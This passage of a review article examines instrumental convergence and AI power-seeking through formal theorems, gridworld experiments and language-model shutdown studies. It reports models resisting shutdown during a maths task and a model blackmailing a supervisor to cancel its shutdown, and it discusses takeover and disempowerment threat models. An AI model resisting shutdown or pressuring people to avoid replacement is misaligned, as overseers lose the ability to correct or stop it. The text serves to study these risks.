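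- (1 + m)/2 with the veto;
- 0.6 + 0.2m with the push.

The veto is better if m is above 1/3. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster has m = 1, and gets 1 from the veto and 0.8 from the push. An agent that cares about only one outcome has m = 0, and gets 0.5 from the veto and 0.6 from the push. If the three utilities are independent uniform draws, m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent prefers the veto two times in three. But if most outcomes are nearly worthless to most agents, m will usually be small and most agents will prefer the push. Tarsney's conditions allow both distributions, so they don't determine which kind of power a random agent would choose.

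The problem is less serious when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser does better in any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose a third option lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 95 per cent and each of the other two 2.5 per cent. That option is always better than the push, and better than the veto unless m is above about 0.95.

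The attempt may still not be worth the risk. Suppose the agent gets absolute power if it succeeds and its worst outcome if it fails. When m = 0, it should try if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. When m = 0.9, the veto is already worth 0.95, so it should try only if its chance is above 95 per cent. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it usually carries great risks. It predicts more if future systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He doesn't argue that these systems' goals will be close to random.

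### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis is incomplete. The thesis relies on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so Bostrom needs to explain what it is to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison.

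The natural baselines for judging whether an action promotes a goal all fail. If we compare the action with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will be rejected if he does anything at all. If we compare it with what would happen otherwise, then writing to the head of department doesn't help an applicant who would have written to the dean with equal success. If we compare it with the chance of success beforehand, then publishing now and then can count as a setback for an academic seeking tenure. He might start with a 91 per cent chance because he will probably publish regularly, and publishing now and then would lower it to 75 per cent, although that is still far better than not publishing.

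Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in contrast to some other action. In his example, whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This should worry us only if those are likely to be Brett's only two choices.

He applies the same reasoning to AI. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two. We could avoid forcing that choice by giving every agent a moderate basic income. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class has a reason to avoid the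 million.

On another account of promotion, based on "fit", an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Extreme resources then don't promote most goals even slightly, because being richer does not in itself bring an agent any closer to having, say, a stick of gum.

Bostrom's examples are usually open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that even when having extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, trying to get them may not be, because the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways.

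This last reply is strong, and it applies to any argument that infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. The gum example is less convincing. Like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, an agent that wants to be as certain as possible of getting its gum might find some use for the other 999,999 dollars, unless it stops caring about extra certainty once success is likely enough. Sharadin also leaves open how often real agents will have a moderate option that serves them as well as an extreme one.

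### Agreement with the MDP theorems

The models agree most clearly when an agent must either accept one fixed outcome or keep a choice among several. With three prizes, Take or Wait is equivalent to the five-state example. Taking the first prize corresponds to off, and waiting corresponds to hub. If the prizes' values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, waiting is best two-thirds of the time, as going through hub was with average reward.

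Tarsney's result about rearranged copies depends on the same exchange of outcomes as the proof for orbits, and it also guarantees only that the larger set at least ties. Using orbits also leads to the same conclusion about the veto and the push. Exchanging outcomes doesn't change m, so the veto is better for every member of an orbit if m is above 1/3, and the push is better for every member if m is below 1/3. The better option therefore differs between orbits, and neither is better for "most" utility functions.

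The MDP theorems already compare one action with another, as Sharadin recommends. But they ignore ties, so they don't count any goal that one dollar serves as well as a million. The claim that having more money is better for "most" goals could therefore be true even if it made no difference for nearly all of them. This is much weaker than the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to get rich.

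None of these results gives survival any special weight. If an agent could choose between two deaths, and its goals could assign different values to them, the two deaths would count for more than a single safe room, just as three off states outnumbered A and B.

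## When does one agent's power come at the expense of others?

The theorems about POWER concern one agent and its environment. Suppose A and B in the five-state example are two jobs that a machine can do only by running on a village's single generator. If the machine had its own solar panel instead, the diagram would be the same, and the same number of reward functions would favour hub. We need a further premise about how the machine's options affect other people to conclude that the villagers lose anything.

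Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal policies will gather resources in ways that leave other agents worse off, extrapolating from their result that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. An agent that resists shutdown is already in conflict with its designers, because they lose the option of switching it off. But they could lose that option and still keep their food, land and political influence.

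Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. They cite earlier experiments that used empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of control. Agents that minimised a human's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximised it were helpful. But human empowerment was part of those agents' goals, and the conjecture is about agents whose goals don't include it.

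### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner (2020), in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, makes a broader claim: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. He counts a reward function as aligned if every policy that stays optimal as the agent becomes more farsighted does what people want.

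The conjecture rests on two claims:

- As long as people still control the future, their long-term ability to get what they want remains reasonably high.
- Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control from people only if it wants power for its own goal.

Turner defends the first claim by arguing that people with energy, time and competence can build a good future in many ways. Human values may be complicated, but few single events would ruin everything people care about while leaving them in control.

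To explain why agents would clash, Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for gaining power. Their reward functions are identical, but each wants power for itself, just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee would compete for the same coffee. Most goals Ogre might have require resources, so Ogre gains power by dethroning Giant. He thinks agents that want power only as a means would compete in the same way.

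This argument depends on scarcity, because agents have no reason to compete for a resource when there is enough for everyone. Turner states the premise in his doctoral thesis: resources are limited, and agents with misspecified objectives will take them from people. That is plausible for an agent that can always use more resources, but much less plausible for one that only wants a single stick of gum.

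Turner allows for exceptions. A goal that is best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and a goal of hurting people is catastrophic for reasons other than power-seeking. An AI that mismanaged a power grid might start a nuclear war by accident. He also sets aside the wider effects of many people deploying such systems. In one scenario of this kind from his thesis, thousands of narrow machine learning systems compete for people's attention and money and become so hard to remove that humanity loses control, without any single system having to seize power.

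Different evidence would count against the conjecture depending on how we read it. Joe Collman, a commenter on Turner's post, pointed out that people teleported to the Moon would tend to die from lack of oxygen, but that giving them oxygen wouldn't necessarily save them. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe even if other dangers would remain without it. Collman took Turner to be making a stronger claim, that whenever a non-malicious goal has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is the reason.

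Suppose an agent had no use for control over people, but its optimal policy poisoned the air as a by-product of running its factories. That agent would be a counterexample to the stronger version. Both versions would be doubtful if most unaligned goals had optimal policies that left people's abilities largely intact. The single-agent theorems can't settle whether most do, because they don't measure anyone else's abilities.

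A proof would also need a formal definition of catastrophe. The post *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* proposes one that compares the agent's value function with humanity's. The agent's value function is partly catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every set of initial beliefs, the expected value for humanity eventually falls below some level and stays there as optimizing power increases. A goal that one optimizer would pursue harmlessly and another harmfully therefore doesn't count. This definition measures how well things turn out for people, whereas Turner's is about what they are still able to achieve.

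### POWER in games

If an environment contains other agents, what one agent can achieve depends on what the others do. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, deal with this by fixing a strategy for every player. A player's POWER is then the highest expected reward it could get if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWERᵢ = E over i's goals [ max over i's actions of E(i's reward, given the others' strategies) ]

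Turner first considered measuring what a player could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop it. This would underestimate what colleagues on a project could each get done, because they rarely do their best to sabotage each other.

The main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, because each player's POWER is at least what its present strategy earns, and those earnings add up to c. The total equals c exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

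Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and player 2 gets the opposite, so c = 0.

| Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Player 1's POWER | Player 2's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| half the time | always | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always | half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
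| half the time | half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, player 2 loses every round but has a POWER of 1, because it would win every round by switching to tails. If player 1 starts choosing at random, player 2 can no longer do this, but player 1's POWER doesn't change. As Stavrianos put it in the comments, improving your play has no effect on your own POWER but reduces your opponents'.

Stavrianos and Turner suggest a general principle they call "power-scarcity". One player tends to gain POWER at another's expense, and POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. Adam Shimi commented that it was pretty obvious that better play in such a game leaves the other players fewer opportunities. Turner replied that he had at first expected the players' total POWER to be the same whatever they did, and the table shows why it isn't.

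It also shows that scarcity in this sense need not involve a transfer, since in the second row Player 2 loses POWER and no one gains any. If both sides play optimally in a two-player constant-sum game, the rules fix how much POWER each has. One side can then gain POWER only if the game changes, for example if that side gets an extra piece.

The more serious limit is that two players in a constant-sum game must have exactly opposite goals. If player 1 came to prefer coins that differ, player 2 would have to prefer coins that match. The theorem doesn't cover a machine that is indifferent to people, because its goals aren't the opposite of theirs.

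At the other extreme, the players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that their total POWER then equals the sum of what each would have in the best case, but this is false without some assumption about coordination. Suppose two players each get 1 if both go right, 0.5 if both go left and 0 otherwise. If both are going left, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5 when it could have been 1, even though neither has taken power from the other.

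### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, studied agents with unrelated goals in a series of simulations. He and Simon Suo computed POWER for a simulated human and a simulated AI in small grids of cells. The procedure had four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
2. Train the human to act optimally while the AI moves at random.
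3. Freeze the human's policy and train the AI to act optimally in its presence.
4. Work out how much reward each then gets from every pair of starting positions, rescale it as in single-agent POWER, and average over many draws.

Harris and Suo keep the human's policy fixed because they assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do, so the human would barely change while the AI learns.

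They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that the positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human. On a grid of 3 × 3 cells, it was about −0.5 when the goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, moved on to a maze with 31 open cells and added a rule that stopped the agents from occupying the same cell:

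| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing cells reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because it gave them a common interest in staying out of each other's way. In one comparison, the human stood still while the AI was either in the next corridor cell or further away at a junction. When the two could share cells, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), where the AI had fewer options. Under the rule, the AI blocked the human's path from the corridor, and the human had more POWER with the AI at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

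Farsighted agents came into greater conflict. The maze had a dead-end corridor in one corner. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was inside the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the way out, and the human's POWER was much lower in those positions. Harris and Suo report informally that this pattern appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount rate above 0.9. This is the clearest case in these experiments of one agent gaining from being able to restrict another, though neither agent aimed to harm the other.

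The correlation was negative even when the agents could pass through each other, because the reward functions gave a separate reward to every combination of positions. For example, the human might want to be in a corner while the AI was in the centre. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, neither would have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation would have been zero. Making rewards depend on both positions is reasonable, since people care about what the machines around them do, but it creates part of the conflict.

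Holding the person's policy fixed while the machine learns also matters, as a game with four outcomes shows. A person chooses top or bottom and a machine chooses left or right. Each combination has one reward for the person and another for the machine, all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As in the simulations, the person first learns while the machine moves at random. The person's choice is then fixed, and the machine learns its best reply.

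| Machine | Person's POWER | Machine's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Can only go left, unrelated goal | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Can go either way, unrelated goal | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Can go either way, same goal as the person | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When the machine gains a choice, the person loses some POWER, because the person can only pick the row with the better average. If the person could see the machine's move before replying, both would have a POWER of 0.67, even if the machine predicted the reply. The machine's choice would then not reduce the person's POWER. The loss in the second row therefore comes from the person's inability to adapt, so Harris and Suo's results are most relevant to a future in which machines outpace any human response.

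The last row agrees with Harris's result on the 3 × 3 grid when both agents had the same reward function. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), so a human with such an AI would rather give it options than keep them. Harris also gave the AI the human's exact goal in some draws and an unrelated one in the rest. The correlation between the two agents' POWER stayed negative until the goals matched in about one draw in five. That threshold depends on this way of mixing goals, and it isn't an estimate of how closely a real system's goals must match ours.

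### When other agents are useful

Many people have more options because other people exist. Someone alone on an island has no rivals for its resources but can't buy medicine.

The five-state example can represent this with one more outcome. Suppose that hub also leads to C, but only with the help of a person, who may switch the machine off at hub before it chooses. Call the probability of that p. With average reward and independent uniform rewards, the machine's POWER at hub is:

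- 3/4 − p/4 if the person is there;
- 2/3 if the machine has got rid of the person.

Getting rid of the person lowers the machine's POWER unless p is above 1/3, so an agent that only wanted more POWER would accept quite a high risk of shutdown in exchange for the person's help.

But the choice that gives a machine more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions, as the earlier example of a detour showed. Suppose p is tiny and the machine could remove the person without penalty. Removal is then optimal for the half of reward functions that rank A or B highest, because the machine doesn't need the person's help with C and does better by avoiding even a small risk. Keeping the person is optimal only for the quarter that rank C highest. The remaining quarter rank off highest, so the machine shuts itself down.

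The nuisance is very slight, however, because with p = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the machine gains at most 0.001 by removing the person. Almost any drawback or danger in doing so would outweigh that gain. Conflict becomes much more attractive if the machine can replace the person, say with a robot that provides the same help. The machine's POWER without the person then rises to 3/4, and removing the person benefits it at any positive p, ignoring the drawbacks of the removal itself.

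Whether machines will need people therefore matters more here than how many options the machines have. But being needed does little to protect people who can't refuse. A machine that needed someone's help to reach C might pay them for it, but it could also force them to help, and its set of options would be the same either way.

### What it means for people to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) divides takeover into two parts, AI systems seizing power and humans being disempowered as a result. He asks what AI empowerment and human disempowerment mean and, separately, which empirical claims must be true for the first to lead to the second. He thinks philosophers can help answer both questions, although they are often poorly placed to estimate how likely those claims are to be true.

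Distinguishing the two parts is useful because either can occur without the other. A machine could gain a lot of power and leave people as able to pursue their goals as before. People could also lose power to a large number of systems that never seized anything, as in the scenario from Turner's thesis.

The word "disempowerment" is ambiguous as well, and the game with four outcomes gives three different answers depending on what we mean by it:

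- If it means being less able to get what one wants, a person who can't adapt loses power when the machine becomes free to choose, because the person's POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.62.
- If it means falling behind, even a person who can adapt loses power. The person's POWER stays at 0.67, but the machine's rises from 0.50 to 0.67.
- If it means being at someone else's mercy, a person loses power even to a machine with the same goal. The person's POWER rises to 0.78, but it would be only 0.45 if the machine turned hostile without warning. A machine that could only go left would leave it at 0.67 whatever the machine wanted.

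In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis point out that agents trained only to do well on a shared task can end up with power so concentrated that one agent's failure or hostility could ruin the result for all of them. They recommend adding a term to the training objective that discourages such concentration. So even agents that want the same thing may have a reason to limit each other's power, if they aren't certain their goals will stay aligned.

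A more direct approach is to make human power the AI's goal. Jessica Taylor, whom Turner quotes in his post on the conjecture, argued that if AI systems pursued the usual instrumental goals on people's behalf, people would keep a large share of the power in the world. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops such an objective and algorithms for computing it. It concludes that "softly" maximising a suitable measure of total human power might be beneficial, and might be safer than directly maximising a utility function.

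A lot depends on what "suitable" means, because one person can gain power at another's expense. Suppose an AI can help Ann in a way that raises her POWER from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers Bob's from 0.5 to 0.3. An AI that maximised the sum of their POWER would do it, because the sum rises from 1.0 to 1.1, but one that maximised the product would not, because the product falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The paper's introduction describes a duty to empower others, "especially those with little power", but a plain sum gives those people no priority.

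In matching pennies, the two players' POWER, as Stavrianos and Turner define it, adds up to 2 when both always show heads and 0 when both play well. Each player has more POWER when the other is easy to beat, so an AI that maximised the total would have a reason to keep people predictable.

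## Do reinforcement learning agents behave as the theorems predict?

To test the original theorems on trained agents, researchers would train a separate agent on each of many reward functions in the same environment, then count how many agents avoid shutdown or move to states with more options. They could draw the reward functions at random or rearrange the rewards of a single one. No published experiment appears to do this in full. Most studies use one reward function, which can show that one goal leads an agent to avoid shutdown but not that most goals do.

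### A direct test

The five-state example would be enough for a first test. Researchers could train 300 agents in long episodes, drawing the reward of every state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each agent. If every agent learns an optimal policy, about 200 should go to hub and 100 to off. If the agents chose between hub and off at random, about 150 would go to hub. Chance would rarely move either hub count by more than 20. Researchers could also train agents on the six ways of arranging the rewards 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 among the terminal states. Four of the six should lead to hub.

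A lower count wouldn't refute the theorems, which are proofs about optimal policies. It would show that training had not produced those policies, or that the set-up differed from the one in the proof. Several ordinary features of training could change the result:

| Set-up | Share of agents that go to hub |
|---|---|
| Long episodes, and every agent learns the best course | 67% |
| Episodes end after two moves | 58% |
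| Episodes end after one move | 50% |
| A quarter of the agents never try hub, so they settle on off | 50% |
| Every agent discovers only one of A and B | 50% |
| Off pays nothing and all other rewards are positive | 100% |
| Off pays nothing and all other rewards are negative | 0% |

An agent that has learned nothing and moves at random also goes to hub half the time. To tell whether the agents in the three rows that show 50 per cent have learned anything, researchers would have to compare each agent's choice with the optimal policy for its own reward function.

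Exploration can be a problem even on tiny grids. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) found that agents that explored by making random moves needed quite a lot of tuning before they earned the available reward. Random reward functions may make this worse. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), simulated robots trained on random rewards behaved weakly or inconsistently. One hardly moved, and another learned in a single training run to run forwards at one speed and backwards at another. The paper does not settle whether another way of drawing the rewards would work better. A robot that hardly moves might also be scoring quite well on a strange reward function, which is another reason to compare it with the optimum.

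In the last two rows of the table, every agent's behavior depends only on the sign of the other rewards, much as it did with the one-time reward for shutdown. So the number of outcomes beyond hub makes no difference, even though the counting argument depends on that number.

A test of whether agents move towards more options also needs a suitable environment. In the earlier four-state example, where the state with the most POWER was usually a detour, well-trained agents should go there only one time in three.

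### Off switches

Leike and colleagues' off-switch task is an early experiment on shutdown avoidance. An agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. Its path crosses a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of holding it until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes its route longer. An interrupted episode scores −100 in total, so the optimal policy is to press the button.

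Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. A2C, which directly adjusts a policy towards actions that did better than expected, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did not. When Rainbow tried to move left and was interrupted, the mechanism substituted moving up, so the algorithm treated the result as the effect of moving up. It therefore never learned that moving left from that cell could fail, and the interruption had no effect on its estimates. Theoretical work had predicted this result, although Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation slightly to get it.

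The same environment and reward function therefore produced opposite behaviour. This is good evidence that whether results about optimal agents carry over to trained ones depends on the training algorithm, even in an environment simple enough for the algorithm to master. The experiment doesn't test a claim about most reward functions, because its designers chose a single one. If the agent had instead earned points for every step it spent in the cell where the interruption happens, being held there would have increased its reward, and it would have had no reason to press the button.

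More training runs don't solve this problem, because they show how reliably an algorithm learns from one reward function but don't test new goals. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) used ten runs of ten million steps for each agent in an off-switch task, and recorded whether the agent first moved towards the button or away from it. Each agent moved the same way first in all ten of its runs. In a direct test of the theorems, discarding bad runs could bias the result if training fails more often for some kinds of goal than for others.

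*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) varied the reward for shutdown itself, testing large and small values in a gridworld where reaching a goal square was worth 32. Across 64 training runs, some training configurations produced agents that accepted shutdown less than 10 per cent of the time. The agents also failed to learn some behaviour that was optimal in theory, and simply went to the goal. These comparisons help designers choose a reward, but a few chosen shutdown rewards are not a representative sample of possible goals.

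### Buttons that delay shutdown

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on preventing shutdown resistance. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to collect coins in small gridworlds. In their main example, an episode ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The gridworld contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can collect at most the coin worth 2 unless it presses the button, which gives it time to reach the coin worth 3.

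Ten agents trained on a conventional reward, equal to the value of the coins collected, learned to press the button with a probability close to 1 and then took the coin worth 3. They earned nearly all the available reward, so weak exploration isn't a serious problem here. But all ten had the same reward function. The three coins have only six arrangements, so it would take little compute to train agents on each one and count how many press the button.

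Thornley and colleagues came closer to this in a second gridworld with two coins. One coin was always worth 1, and they drew the other's value from between 0.01 and 100. They trained ten conventional agents for each value and recorded how often each agent chose the longer episode. This varies only one number in the reward function.

The expected result also depends on the layout. If pressing the button gives access to one coin and leaving it alone gives access to the other, the counting argument predicts no tendency either way. Thornley and colleagues spread their values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws should be above 1, and optimal agents would choose the longer episode about half the time. To test for a tendency to stay on, they would need more coins beyond the button. If there were nine such coins, time to collect only one, and all ten values came from the same distribution,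 nine agents in ten should press the button.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended the work to neural networks. The researchers trained agents with PPO and A2C on 976 gridworlds of up to 5 × 5 cells and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured "neutrality", the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice between episode lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

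The conventional agents had a neutrality of 0.000 on the new gridworlds, meaning that each nearly always chose the same episode length in a given gridworld. They had this firm preference without being close to optimal, since they collected only about two thirds of the coin value available for the length they chose. This is useful evidence about trained agents because the layouts were unfamiliar. But a neutrality of zero doesn't show whether the agents pressed the button or left it alone.

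The coins and layouts differed between gridworlds, so in one sense the agents encountered many reward functions. But the environment changed along with the rewards, and every coin had a positive value, so extra time could only help, apart from the steps needed to reach the button. In the paper's example, the agent can either take a coin worth 2 in the default time or press the button and take a coin worth 4, but it can't collect both. If the coins were swapped, the agent would have no reason to press the button.

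Both teams also trained agents with a reward they call DReST, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same episode length. It encourages the agent to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time. On the new gridworlds, these agents had a neutrality of about 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of the two lengths about 79 per cent of the time, so the agents still favoured one length. They collected about 74 per cent of the available coin value, more than the conventional agents did.

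An optimal DReST agent chooses both lengths equally often, whatever the coins are worth and wherever they are placed. The theorems don't rule this out, because DReST's reward depends on what the agent did in earlier episodes as well as on the current state. This behaviour suggests that designers can sometimes weaken a preference about shutdown without finding a goal that favours shutdown.

### Power in text games

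The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a much richer definition of power than gridworld experiments, in which agents have very little they could take from anyone. It consists of 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses from a list of actions, with labels for behaviour such as seeking power, deceiving people and causing harm. Pan and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents to earn the points that the games award for achievements, and reported some tension between earning points and behaving ethically.

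This tension could come from the stories. If a game's author gives points for seizing the throne, an agent trained to earn points will try to seize it, which mostly reflects what the author found exciting. Comparing games doesn't isolate the effect of the reward function, because the environment changes too. A direct test would keep one game and move the points between its achievements, so that some agents earned them for becoming king and others for retiring to a farm. The theorems would be relevant if many of the agents with modest goals also gathered money and allies along the way.

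### How much has the evidence improved?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, considered the formal case for power-seeking relatively strong but called the empirical evidence "currently weak". She found some demonstrations in toy environments but no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Her example of a toy demonstration was the Off-Switch Game, a mathematical model of a robot that can stop a human from switching it off. Because that model involves no trained agent, the evidence from trained agents was even thinner than her summary suggests.

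Hadshar suggested that power-seeking may require systems that are more capable, or that pursue goals more consistently, than those of the time. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of real-world cases, but not for the lack of direct tests, because even a very simple learning algorithm can find the optimal policy in the five-state example.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) writes that researchers have now measured power-seeking "at gridworld scale", and cites Harris's software for computing POWER. Harris's simulations use many reward functions to measure how much reward agents could get from each position. They don't measure how many agents move to positions with more POWER.

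The gridworld studies since 2023 have improved the evidence that conventional training can give agents a firm preference about how long they keep running, and that with neural networks this preference carries over to unfamiliar layouts. They don't show what share of reward functions would make agents prefer to run for longer. Evidence from language models has grown faster but is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that the rate of instrumental behaviour in one model rose from 25.0 to 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

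A positive result in the five-state example would mainly confirm that the algorithm finds optimal policies in a very small environment. Testing Krakovna and Kramar's claim about situations that never came up in training would be more informative. A learner that stores a separate value for every state can't be used for this test, because it learns nothing about states it never visits. A neural network can generalise, but if no off switch appeared in its training input, its response to one may depend largely on its random initial weights.

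The theorem assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead in the new situation. Researchers could approximate this by letting agents explore the new environment without reward, so that they learn what the off switch does but not whether to use it. In a maze like Brown and Young's, one object could switch the agent off and several others could lead to lasting outcomes. Researchers could then measure whether the share of agents that avoid the off switch rises as they add lasting outcomes.

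## Do language-model agents seek power or resist shutdown?

Language models can learn what an off switch does from their training text, without having to try one. This removes one obstacle to testing agents in situations that never came up in training. But the same text includes decades of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown may be imitating them. It could also be resisting as a means of completing its task, because its instructions were confusing, or because training gave it a habit of finishing whatever it starts.

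### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and a command for requesting each problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

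When the user's prompt asked the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that the model should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025) attributed shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times for each version of the prompt. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

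| Instructions and timing | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

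The first figure overstates the resistance, because a model that only tried to save its work also counted as non-compliant. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each. A small replication published by BlueDot found that o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and finding none in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent.

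Thorstad thinks these results give little support to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe. There are good reasons for caution, since Palisade tested a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions. He also says that resistance vanished when the models learned why they had to shut down, but DeepMind's experiment doesn't show this. DeepMind added the information about replacement to instructions that had already eliminated resistance, so the experiment shows only that resistance didn't return when the models had that information.

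### Finishing the task or staying alive?

Models that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted when they faced being wiped, or when they had already handed in their answers, so DeepMind's results are good evidence against a strong survival drive. Palisade's researchers don't claim there was one, and they also think the models were largely trying to finish their task. The remaining disagreement is about whether resisting shutdown to finish a task counts as instrumental convergence.

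A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the models' resistance to shutdown was an example of instrumental convergence. The models saw that shutdown would get in the way of their goal, but gave more weight to a clear instruction when they had one. Developers can add an instruction against each harmful step they think of, but they won't think of them all. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists because shutdown would stop it from doing its present task. In the general form, training has made the model preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The narrow form is enough to explain the experiment's result. The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a goal is convergent precisely when the narrow reasoning applies to one task after another.

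The commenter is right about the original argument, in which Omohundro's chess robot also avoids shutdown only because it wants to play chess. But the distinction matters in practice, because a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task stops resisting when the task is done. Boudry's claim that language models are indifferent to interruption seems to be true of some models only after they finish their task. An agent with an open-ended task might never become indifferent.

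Gemini was also confused in some runs. DeepMind used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it had been warned about shutdown and still didn't comply. In 89 per cent of them, the reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Runs where Gemini failed to comply without expressing this doubt made up fewer than 2 per cent of all runs with that prompt. But its reasoning also mentioned the unfinished task or the work it might lose, so confusion and trying to finish the task overlap as explanations.

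### Blackmail and replacement

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety report it published with the model in 2025, described a more dramatic case. Claude had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Blackmail could be an instrumental step here, but the emails also supply a secret, a threat and a deadline, as a thriller would. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that models in such experiments behaved differently when they seemed to think they were being tested, and that it can be unclear whether a model is showing its own tendencies or playing a character.

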